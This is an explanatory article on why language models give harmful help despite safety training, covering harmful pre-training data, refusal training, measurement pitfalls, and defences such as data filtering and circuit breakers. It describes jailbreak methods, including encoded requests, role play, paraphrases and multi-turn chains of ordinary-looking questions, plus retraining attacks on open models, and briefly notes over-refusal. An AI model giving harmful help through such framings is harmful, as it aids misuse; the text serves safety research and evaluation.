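# Harmful pre-training data, safety gaps in language models, and whether models recognise where they are vulnerable

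## How language models acquire harmful knowledge and learn to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment is and picking one. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of which comes from the web. Later, safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude go through both stages. They usually refuse harmful requests that are plainly worded, but they refuse other harmful requests less reliably. A safety gap is a set of inputs on which a model gives harmful help even though it refuses plainly worded requests for the same thing.

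### Pre-training on web text

Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token a little more probable. This procedure does not distinguish good text from bad, so learning to predict posts on an abusive forum teaches the model abuse, just as learning to predict a chemistry textbook teaches it some chemistry.

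To estimate how much harmful text pre-training data contains, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sampled a million pages from each of three common sources: Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections derived from it. The study sorted pages by intent, separating toxic pages, which promote harm or explain how to cause it, from topical pages, which discuss the same subjects neutrally, as a news report on a riot does. It covered hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm.

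| Source | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

The make-up of the toxic share also differs. Sexual content accounts for more than half of it in Common Crawl and less than a quarter in FineWeb, where self-harm material is the largest group. All these figures cover English pages and are estimates, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels. On 491 pages that human experts had also labelled, it found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. That test set had a high proportion of harmful pages. On the ordinary web, where such pages are rare, false alarms may make up a larger share of the flagged pages.

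A small percentage of toxic pages can still amount to a lot of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) used 500 billion tokens of web text to pre-train research models that they did not intend to compete with the best models of their size. A corpus that large would contain about 10 billion toxic tokens if it had C4's rate of toxic pages and those pages were of average length.

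### What pre-training leaves behind

Training on such text can give a model factual knowledge that someone could misuse. O'Brien and colleagues measure this knowledge in biology with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Experts wrote its questions to be harmless in themselves but to track knowledge relevant to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until the one trained on unfiltered data scored about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. The score is only a proxy for dangerous capability, because a model can grasp the background science without being able to guide an attack. Much of this knowledge also appears in ordinary scientific papers, which a count of toxic pages would miss.

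A model's tendency to produce toxic text is a separate issue because it concerns what the model writes unprompted or with slight provocation. Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 snippets of web pages in two and had six base models (models fresh from pre-training, with no safety training) continue the first part. A classifier that read each opening and continuation together labelled about 27 percent of the results toxic. The share was about 10 percent after a harmless opening and 76 percent after a toxic one. The 76 percent figure probably overstates the models' toxicity, because a toxic opening could earn the label on its own. The researchers also placed the cuts where they expected the worst continuations.

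Pre-training can also give models the ability to recognise harm, which content moderation depends on. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this ability separately from the tendency to produce harmful text. To measure production, they gave models openings likely to draw toxic continuations and scored the output with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier. To measure recognition, they trained the same models further on labelled examples of hate speech and social bias and checked their labels on new examples. When they removed toxic pages from the pre-training corpus, the models' output became less toxic, but the models also became worse at recognising hate speech and social bias.

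Researchers use "toxic" and "harmful" loosely, so their results may not be comparable. In *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of 372 studies, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort harmful content into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, which can overlap. Perspective API detects profanity, insults and threats. Mendu and colleagues include health misinformation and guides to fraud. O'Brien and colleagues are concerned about biology text that may contain no profanity or insults, so a finding about insults may not apply to it.

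### How safety training teaches refusal

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on good answers to sample requests, written by people or another model, using the same next-token prediction as in pre-training. These answers include polite refusals of harmful requests. Preference training typically follows. The model produces two or more answers to a request, a human rater or a rating model picks the better one, and the algorithm makes similar answers more probable. If raters keep preferring refusals over harmful help, the model becomes likely to refuse.

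Refusal is a learned behaviour in which the model declines to help, often with a stock apology. The wording is regular enough that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, detect refusals by searching answers for common phrases. By this measure, three open chat models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) refused between 96 and 100 percent of the harmful instructions in a standard test set that states its requests plainly. Models also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" the lights in a room because the word "kill" sounds alarming.

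Neither step is designed to remove what the model learned in pre-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies in which safety training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic output but left it in place.

### Natural and adversarial distribution shift

Safety training uses examples, and no set of examples covers everything users will type. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later.

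Suppose a school trains a homework assistant to withhold the answers to a geography quiz, and in every training example a pupil asks outright for the answer to a numbered question. A pupil planning a holiday then asks which river runs through Vienna, which happens to be question four, and the assistant answers. This is natural distribution shift, in which a request differs from the training examples through ordinary wording or topic, without disguise. Another pupil scrambles the letters of question four so that the assistant will not recognise it. This is adversarial shift, in which someone deliberately alters a forbidden request so that it passes. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, call it "malicious distribution shift". The distinction depends on the wording of the request, not the sender's motive, since Ren and colleagues used an attack program to write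 their ordinary-looking requests.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report failures as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test goals on which a judge finds the model gave harmful help. The judge can be a person but is more often another language model, because human labelling is slow and expensive. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attempts, and an experimenter may try each goal once or hundreds of times.

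The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times in 100 is almost certain to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 percent with 392 answers per goal to choose from, and another scored 31 percent with one. In their own experiment, they drew 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered test requests from a Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got a success rate of 83 percent. An earlier evaluation of the same model, with one answer per request and a different judge, had reported 31 percent.

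Judges err as well, and their errors do not cancel out. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate one should expect to read off is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers 50 percent of the time, and a judge that is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. This could happen if the judge flags 90 percent of the harmful and 30 percent of the harmless answers from the first system (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60), but 76 and 16 percent from the second (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46). The test requests can also be flawed. Of ten supposedly harmful political requests in one published set, the researchers found only one whose fulfilment would clearly break the policy in question.

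*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people relabel 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, about 22 percent. (The paper prints 78 percent beside that count, but it also describes most of the scores as being at the harmless end, which fits 22 percent.) Because the sample includes only flagged answers, it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the result describes the harder cases. The labellers also rated willingness to comply, and counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. An attack success rate based on this standard measures compliance more than whether the answers could be used to cause harm.

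### Hidden states, directions and probes

Attack success rate describes a model from outside, by its answers. Several disputes about safety gaps concern what goes on inside it.

A language model processes text in layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which often has thousands of entries. The layer takes the token's list from the previous layer and adds an update from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second update computed from the token's own numbers. Because of attention, the hidden state at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, and researchers often read it there. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries, and a single entry seldom has an obvious meaning.

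Averages are more informative. If hidden states had only two entries, they might average (3, 1) over many harmful requests and (1, 1) over many harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0), which points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. A new request with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5 along this direction. The harmful average scores 6 and the harmless average 2, so the new request scores closer to the harmful average. Zhao and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless instructions and a refusal direction from refused and accepted ones, and find that the two differ.

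A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's hidden states or other internal quantities. The most common kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each value it reads, adds up the weighted values, and compares the total with a cut-off. Li and colleagues, for example, ran 8,960 texts with human toxicity labels through a model and recorded internal values at the last token. They trained probes on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest.

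A probe that does well on texts it has not seen shows that the model's internal activations contain, in a simple form, information that helps distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. It does not show whether the model uses that information when it writes an answer. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with harm in the test data, such as a subject or a style of wording.

### AUROC

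Probes and many judges produce scores, and researchers often grade scores by AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Take four requests and a probe for harmful intent:

| Request | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.9 |
| B | harmful | 0.4 |
| C | harmless | 0.6 |
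| D | harmless | 0.2 |

Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one gives four pairs. A ranks above both C and D, and B ranks above D but below C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half.) Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the order tends to be reversed.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off. The probe gets two of the four requests right with a cut-off of 0.5 and three with a cut-off of 0.3, but its AUROC is 0.75 either way. For one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across types of attack on a Llama 3.1 model, so a better cut-off could not have helped it much. The value depends on which cases count as positive. A probe could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still do no better than chance at separating the harmful requests that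 the model answers from those it refuses.

### The competing views

Researchers disagree about what causes safety gaps and how to close them. Some think safety training covers too few kinds of request and want to broaden it. Others want to remove harmful material before training, arguing that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Opponents of this approach argue that a model must see harmful material to recognise and resist it. Still others think models already recognise the harm in many requests they answer, but that this recognition fails to trigger a refusal. Settling the disagreement requires knowing whether broader safety training works on kinds of request that nobody thought to include, and whether a model that loses harmful knowledge also loses the ability to recognise harm. It also requires knowing whether a model's internal signals of harm remain reliable on unfamiliar inputs,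 whether they predict which requests the model will wrongly answer, and whether a model can report its own weak points.

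## The view that safety training covers too few kinds of request

Safety training may fail on harmful requests that look ordinary because it includes so few of them. Pre-training teaches a model how a harmful topic connects to a very large number of innocent ones. For example, it links poisons to farming, medicine, detective fiction and court cases, and the model can move easily between them. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and most are single questions that openly ask for harmful help. On this view, the model learns to refuse requests that resemble those examples and keeps answering the rest.

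In the geography example, the homework assistant's training covers pupils who ask for the answer to question four, but the Danube is also the answer to questions about a waltz, a cycling route and the history of the Habsburgs. No list of examples could include every such question. The assistant can't refuse to discuss rivers either, because most questions about rivers have nothing to do with the quiz. It needs to learn, in general, what to withhold. If more varied examples would teach it this, developers could close safety gaps without filtering the pre-training data.

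### Mismatched generalisation

The idea dates from the first wave of popular chatbots. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why models that refuse plain harmful requests answer altered versions of them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training did not cover. When a request requires one of those abilities, the model responds competently but without the caution it shows elsewhere.

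One test of mismatched generalisation used harmful requests written in a standard computer encoding, which replaces words with strings of letters and digits. Large models learn this encoding from web text, but safety training is unlikely to include it. In the most effective version, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of 32 harmful requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38 percent. With the same requests in plain English, the figures were 3 and 0 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave on-topic answers to only 3 percent of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

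Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since safety training would have to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Their results fit the view that safety training covers too few kinds of request, but they also suggest that adding the missing kinds one at a time will not fix the problem. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that relied on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request in the same form. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked.

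Wei and colleagues could not inspect commercial models' training data, and they call their evidence for both explanations indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents mismatched generalisation as a form of overfitting, in which a model learns the patterns in its safety examples too closely. It tests this idea by combining attack techniques that a model's defences can handle separately. However, encodings and combined attacks are adversarial shifts that few ordinary users would produce by accident.

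### Failures on ordinary-looking questions

Ren and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 for the same weakness without the disguise. They used conversations of up to five ordinary-looking questions, which GPT-4o wrote to serve a harmful goal. The goals came from HarmBench, a standard test set, and the researchers tried up to three conversations for each. GPT-4o also scored the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and an attack counted as successful only if an answer received the highest score.

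| Model | Ren and colleagues' method | Without adapting to the target | Best earlier multi-turn method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 74.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 80.5% | 62.0% |
| o1-preview | 60.0% | not tested | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 65.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Average | 77.7% | 72.7% (five models) | 49.3% |

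The paper's text gives 45.0 percent for the earlier method, but the results for the individual models average 49.3 percent. The best earlier single-message method averaged 50.8 percent.

The "without adapting" column is the most relevant one for natural distribution shift. In the full method, the attack program rewords questions that the target refuses. This is adversarial shift by the definition used here, because the questions are deliberately altered to get past a refusal. When Ren and colleagues sent the prewritten questions unchanged, the average over the five models fell only from 81.2 to 72.7 percent, so most of the effect does not depend on reacting to refusals.

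Two checks make the success rates more believable. Ren and colleagues had ten people label each conversation in a sample and used the majority label. This gave success rates of 80 percent on Llama-3-8B, 88 percent on GPT-4o and 70 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 74, 82 and 74 percent from the automated judge. The method also outperformed the best earlier multi-turn method while asking fewer questions, with an average of 8.7 per goal across five models compared with 11.8.

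Another experiment bears on the claim that each harmful topic has many innocent connections. Ren and colleagues sorted the connections into six kinds and tested each separately. On GPT-4o, questions based on a single kind succeeded for between 32 and 52 percent of goals, and all six together succeeded for 80 percent. Different kinds seem to expose different gaps, although using more kinds also means more tries. The gaps also overlap considerably, since all six together would succeed for about 97 percent of goals if success with each kind were independent of success with the others. Some goals apparently resist all six kinds of question, which is a slightly better result than the coverage view implies.

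Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found similar failures with single questions in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*. Their method, ReG-QA, has language models write questions related to a harmful request, without telling them to evade refusal or tailoring the questions to the target model. On JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests, it had an attack success rate of 82 percent against GPT-4 and 93 percent against GPT-3.5. The method generates many questions for each request, which gives the target model many chances to fail, so these rates are a poor measure of the risk from any single question.

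Addepalli and colleagues define the questions they are interested in mathematically. If x is a harmful request, the set of natural related questions is

T(x, ε) = { x′ in D_nat : 1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε }.

Here Enc is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. A question with a cosine of 0.8 to the request has a distance of 0.2, so it counts as related when ε is 0.3. The question must also belong to D_nat, the texts that occur naturally in the model's training distribution. The distance is easy to calculate, but nobody can directly check whether a question belongs to D_nat, so Addepalli and colleagues rely on having produced the questions without optimisation or instructions to deceive.

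On this view, the safety-training examples form a small region, mostly inside the much larger region of pre-training text. Wei and colleagues' encoded requests lie far from the small region, while ReG-QA questions lie closer. Addepalli and colleagues report that even simple paraphrases of harmful requests can get past GPT-4, and they suspect that safety training relies too much on a request's wording and too little on its intent.

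The coverage view does not easily explain the paraphrase result. A paraphrase is hardly a new kind of request, so a model that fails on one has not generalised well even within the kinds it was trained on. Adding more kinds might not fix that weakness.

The ReG-QA questions also remain largely effective against defences that randomly alter a request or swap words for synonyms. Such defences work against many attacks because those attacks depend on exact wording, but the failures that Addepalli and colleagues found evidently don't depend on it.

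In *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that safety training creates only local "safety regions" within a model's knowledge. However, most of the 23 open models they tested were small or old.

### How natural the questions are

Machines wrote both sets of questions, starting from a harmful goal. A person interested in history might well ask one of Ren and colleagues' questions, but is less likely to ask, by chance, five in a row that lead towards harmful detail. The success rates therefore measure how often a search finds a gap. Researchers would need a sample of real conversations to learn how often users find one by accident.

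Addepalli and colleagues argue that pre-training text captures the variety of what users will type, so questions close to that text fairly represent normal use. But they also say that details in their questions act as cues that make a harmful answer more likely. Ordinary questions on the same subject might not contain such cues.

Ren and colleagues ran their questions through Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta built to detect unsafe text, and it rated them much less likely to be unsafe than the plainly worded requests. However, Llama Guard 2 was more lenient than the human labellers it was compared with. It found harmful answers in 60 percent of the GPT-4o conversations, while people found them in 88 percent. A low score from this classifier shows that the questions would get past one automated filter, but it doesn't show that they resemble ordinary use.

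This matters little to someone worried about misuse, because a determined person can use the same program that the researchers used. It matters more for the coverage view, which is meant to explain failures on requests that nobody has engineered, because the evidence comes from lightly engineered ones.

### Whether pre-training is the cause

Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to a disparity between pre-training and safety-training data. Their experiments vary the questions but neither kind of data, so they assume this cause rather than test it. A direct test would give identical safety training to models with different pre-training data, then count the failures. Studies that filter harmful text before pre-training come closer to this test than any experiment that only varies prompts.

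Their indirect evidence is that the same questions work on different companies' models. They reason that these models learned the same associations from similar web text. But the companies may also use similar safety-training methods and leave out similar things, and they all train their models to be helpful. Any of these would produce shared failures.

The effect of conversation length is equally hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues succeeded on 51.0 percent of goals with GPT-4o when they asked at most two questions per conversation, and on 84.5 percent when the limit was five. On Llama-3-70B, the rate rose from 74.0 to 85.5 percent. Longer conversations may include kinds of request that safety training didn't cover. They also give the model more chances to fail, and a model that has already answered three questions may be more likely to answer a fourth. This last explanation is closer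 to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation.

Training on more kinds of request is the natural remedy only for mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues trace the other cause, competing objectives, to what training rewards, so neither more data nor a bigger model would remove the conflict.

A harder case is a conversation in which no single question deserves a refusal. Training a model to refuse each of the opening questions would make it useless for history or chemistry homework. The model would have to detect where the conversation as a whole was heading. A larger collection of single requests would not teach it to do that, though examples of whole conversations might.

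### Training on broader examples

Ren and colleagues tried this remedy. They began with 600 harmful instructions, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and used their own attack method to produce conversations in which a model eventually gave harmful help. They put in a refusal where the harmful help first appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,680 of these safety examples, mixed with twice as many ordinary instructions.

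They also tried circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful output instead of only teaching refusal wording. For comparison, they included two defences that change the request but not the model.

| Defence on Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Rephrasing the request | 54.0% |
| Adding optimised protective text to the request | 54.0% |
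| Fine-tuning on multi-turn data | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers on single-turn data | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers on multi-turn data | 16.5% |

(The main experiment gave 79.0 percent for the same model without a defence.)

These large improvements are the best experimental support for the coverage view. The two circuit-breaker models provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same training method. Multi-turn data lowered the rate from 28.0 to 16.5 percent.

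But circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 goals, so a four-point difference could be chance. Even so, changing the training method helped roughly as much as adding conversations to the data. If missing examples were the whole problem, a model trained only on single requests should have stayed much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

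Ren and colleagues also trained a version on 500 safety examples, and its attack success rate was 34 percent. Using more than three times as many examples of the same sort reduced this by only two percentage points.

The extra training also made the model less useful. After training on 1,680 examples, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.9 to 73.3, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 58.5 to 52.4. Its rating on MT-Bench, which grades conversation, fell from 6.61 to 6.0, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Training on 500 examples gave most of the safety benefit with about half the loss on the mathematics and programming tests.

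Ren and colleagues report these side effects for the fine-tuned models but not for the circuit-breaker models, which had the best safety result. None of the four tests counts refusals of harmless requests. This omission is important because the defence teaches a model to stop partway through ordinary-looking conversations. A model could reach a low attack success rate by refusing too readily across whole subjects, and these tests would probably not detect it.

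The larger problem is that the same attack method produced both the training and the test conversations. Ren and colleagues used different harmful goals for training and testing, and a different model wrote the training questions. The results therefore show that the training generalises to new goals, but not whether it generalises to a kind of conversation that the method would never produce. Supporting the coverage view would require evidence of the second kind. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to several other methods, and a model trained against one style of conversation may likewise remain vulnerable to others.

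### Multi-turn safety in recent models

The models that Ren and colleagues attacked are now old. Newer models still fail in some multi-turn conversations, even when they refuse almost every plainly worded request, but published figures don't show how much models have improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not directly compare published multi-turn attack success rates because the studies differ in their harmful goals, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

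The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. For attacks that used less common languages, the average success rate was 96.0 percent when the judge searched for keywords and 2.7 percent when a language model applied a detailed scoring guide. Changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods.

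*ADVERSA* (2026) tested three models in conversations with an automated attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 gave full harmful help in two of five conversations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. With so few conversations, the true failure rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Gemini also had an easier test, because the attacking model refused to take three of its ten possible turns.

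The timing of the failures is more informative than the rate. All three came in the first round, in response to a request that claimed an academic or technical purpose. Only one conversation in the study showed a model refusing and later complying after the request was reframed. A multi-turn test can therefore record failures that multiple turns did not cause. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classifies claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives, so these failures are doubtful evidence for the coverage view.

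Developers run larger tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, gives results for five of its models. Anthropic's policy experts specify a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. A conversation passes if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives pass rates in percent, with Anthropic's margins of error. "API" means direct access for software developers without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), and Claude.ai is the consumer service, which has one.

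| Model | Child safety, API | Child safety, Claude.ai | Suicide and self-harm, API | Suicide and self-harm, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 ± 4 | 99 ± 2 | 69 ± 9 | 90 ± 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 ± 3 | 96 ± 2 | 63 ± 10 | 90 ± 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 ± 5 | 96 ± 3 | 58 ± 14 | 96 ± 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 89 ± 5 | not offered | 54 ± 14 | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 ± 3 | 96 ± 2 | 61 ± 10 | 85 ± 7 |

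The same models do far better on single requests. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful child-safety request and to 99.28 percent of the single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. The comparison is inexact because the multi-turn tests use their own grading rules, and a conversation about suicide can fail because the model responded poorly to someone in distress, even if it gave no harmful help. Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra monitoring it applies to live services.

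Its description of the failures resembles what Ren and colleagues found. Opus 5 remains susceptible to "seemingly benign framings", particularly requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role play. In one child-safety test, the fictional user asked it to research abusers' tactics. Opus 5 assumed a good purpose and supplied detailed material in the context of prevention. It refused when later turns made bad intent more apparent. Anthropic considers the first response too detailed, although the information is generally available and a teacher or parent might want it.

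Models show signs of progress on this kind of judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation.

On child safety, Opus 5 scores 86 percent through the API and 99 percent in Claude.ai, which adds a system prompt but no further safety training. Some of the gain may come from extended reasoning, which is always on in Claude.ai but on for only part of the API tests. If the rest comes from the system prompt, the model could already handle most of the conversations it failed, and a shortage of training examples cannot be the whole reason it failed them. A defender of the coverage view could reply that Anthropic wrote the system prompt's child-safety instructions with these failures in mind, so the instructions address a known kind of request and might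 not help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

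## The view that harmful material should be removed before training

Broader safety training still depends on someone thinking of the right kinds of request to include. Filtering the pre-training data would avoid that problem, because a model can't reveal something it never learned, however the request is worded. If the homework assistant had never read which river runs through Vienna, it could not give the answer away in a conversation about waltzes or cycling routes. Supporters of filtering want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as the biology behind weapons, out of models in the same way.

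The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing methods of making safeguards survive retraining fail within several hundred parameter updates. They think a little further training brings back the knowledge that safety training left in place. If the harmful material had been filtered out before training, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

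### How document filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent their models from learning the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests. Their main corpus had about 410 million documents, so they screened all of them with a check that took little compute, then checked the flagged ones more carefully.

The low-compute check searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, extracted candidate terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target topics and classified each as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the remaining terms, about 92 percent of the total, stay in the corpus without further review.

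The careful check uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The model estimates the probability that a passage contains the target knowledge. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a Llama model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other formats. The filter discards a document if any part of it scores above about 0.01. This low cut-off lets few target documents through but also removes many harmless ones.

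Building the filter and running it on the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83 percent of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. Rewriting papers to train the classifier accounted for about half of the filtering operations, so a developer who reused the classifier would need less compute.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and more sample instructions. The "strong filter" removed every document that the term search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.4 percent in the second. The "weak filter" treated the web text the same way, but in the second phase it used the classifier to review the flagged documents and removed 5.0 percent of documents.

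The weak version replaced the removed documents with ones that the search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The filtered models also trained twice on a little of their remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues also used two harder versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers it rates most likely. Guessing scores 25 percent on all three versions.

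| Model | Full WMDP-Bio | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They stayed well above chance when the options were shown, so they may have kept some knowledge or still been using clues in the answers. Filtering had little effect on the general tests, which covered factual knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading. The weak filter's apparent gain on these tests comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

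The researchers tested whether other ways of asking would elicit the knowledge by giving the models worked examples or adding text optimised to produce correct answers. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. This is the most direct support for the claim that wording doesn't matter when the knowledge is missing.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text, on the theory that misinforming a model would make it safer than leaving it ignorant. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

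None of these models had ordinary chat training, so the results don't include an attack success rate on conversations like those Ren and colleagues used. They show that filtering can remove the facts a harmful answer would need, but not how often a filtered chat assistant would still try to help.

### Resistance to further training

To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter had kept out. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pre-training, such as circuit breakers.

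The contrast was even clearer after retraining on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia text quickly stopped the circuit breakers from working but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. Companies often adapt open models to their own documents, and this can undo safeguards by accident.

The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They don't know how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

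### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. A chat assistant with web search could find such text itself.

Circuit breakers helped in this test, and combining them with filtering protected the model better across the range of attacks than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

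How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model the right document could also read it without the model's help. Their test used questions that are easy to answer with a single abstract, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone combine and apply many difficult documents.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

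Removing a whole document because of one unwanted paragraph wastes the rest of the text, but short passages in otherwise harmless documents can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents can only keep such pages with the French included or remove them along with all their English.

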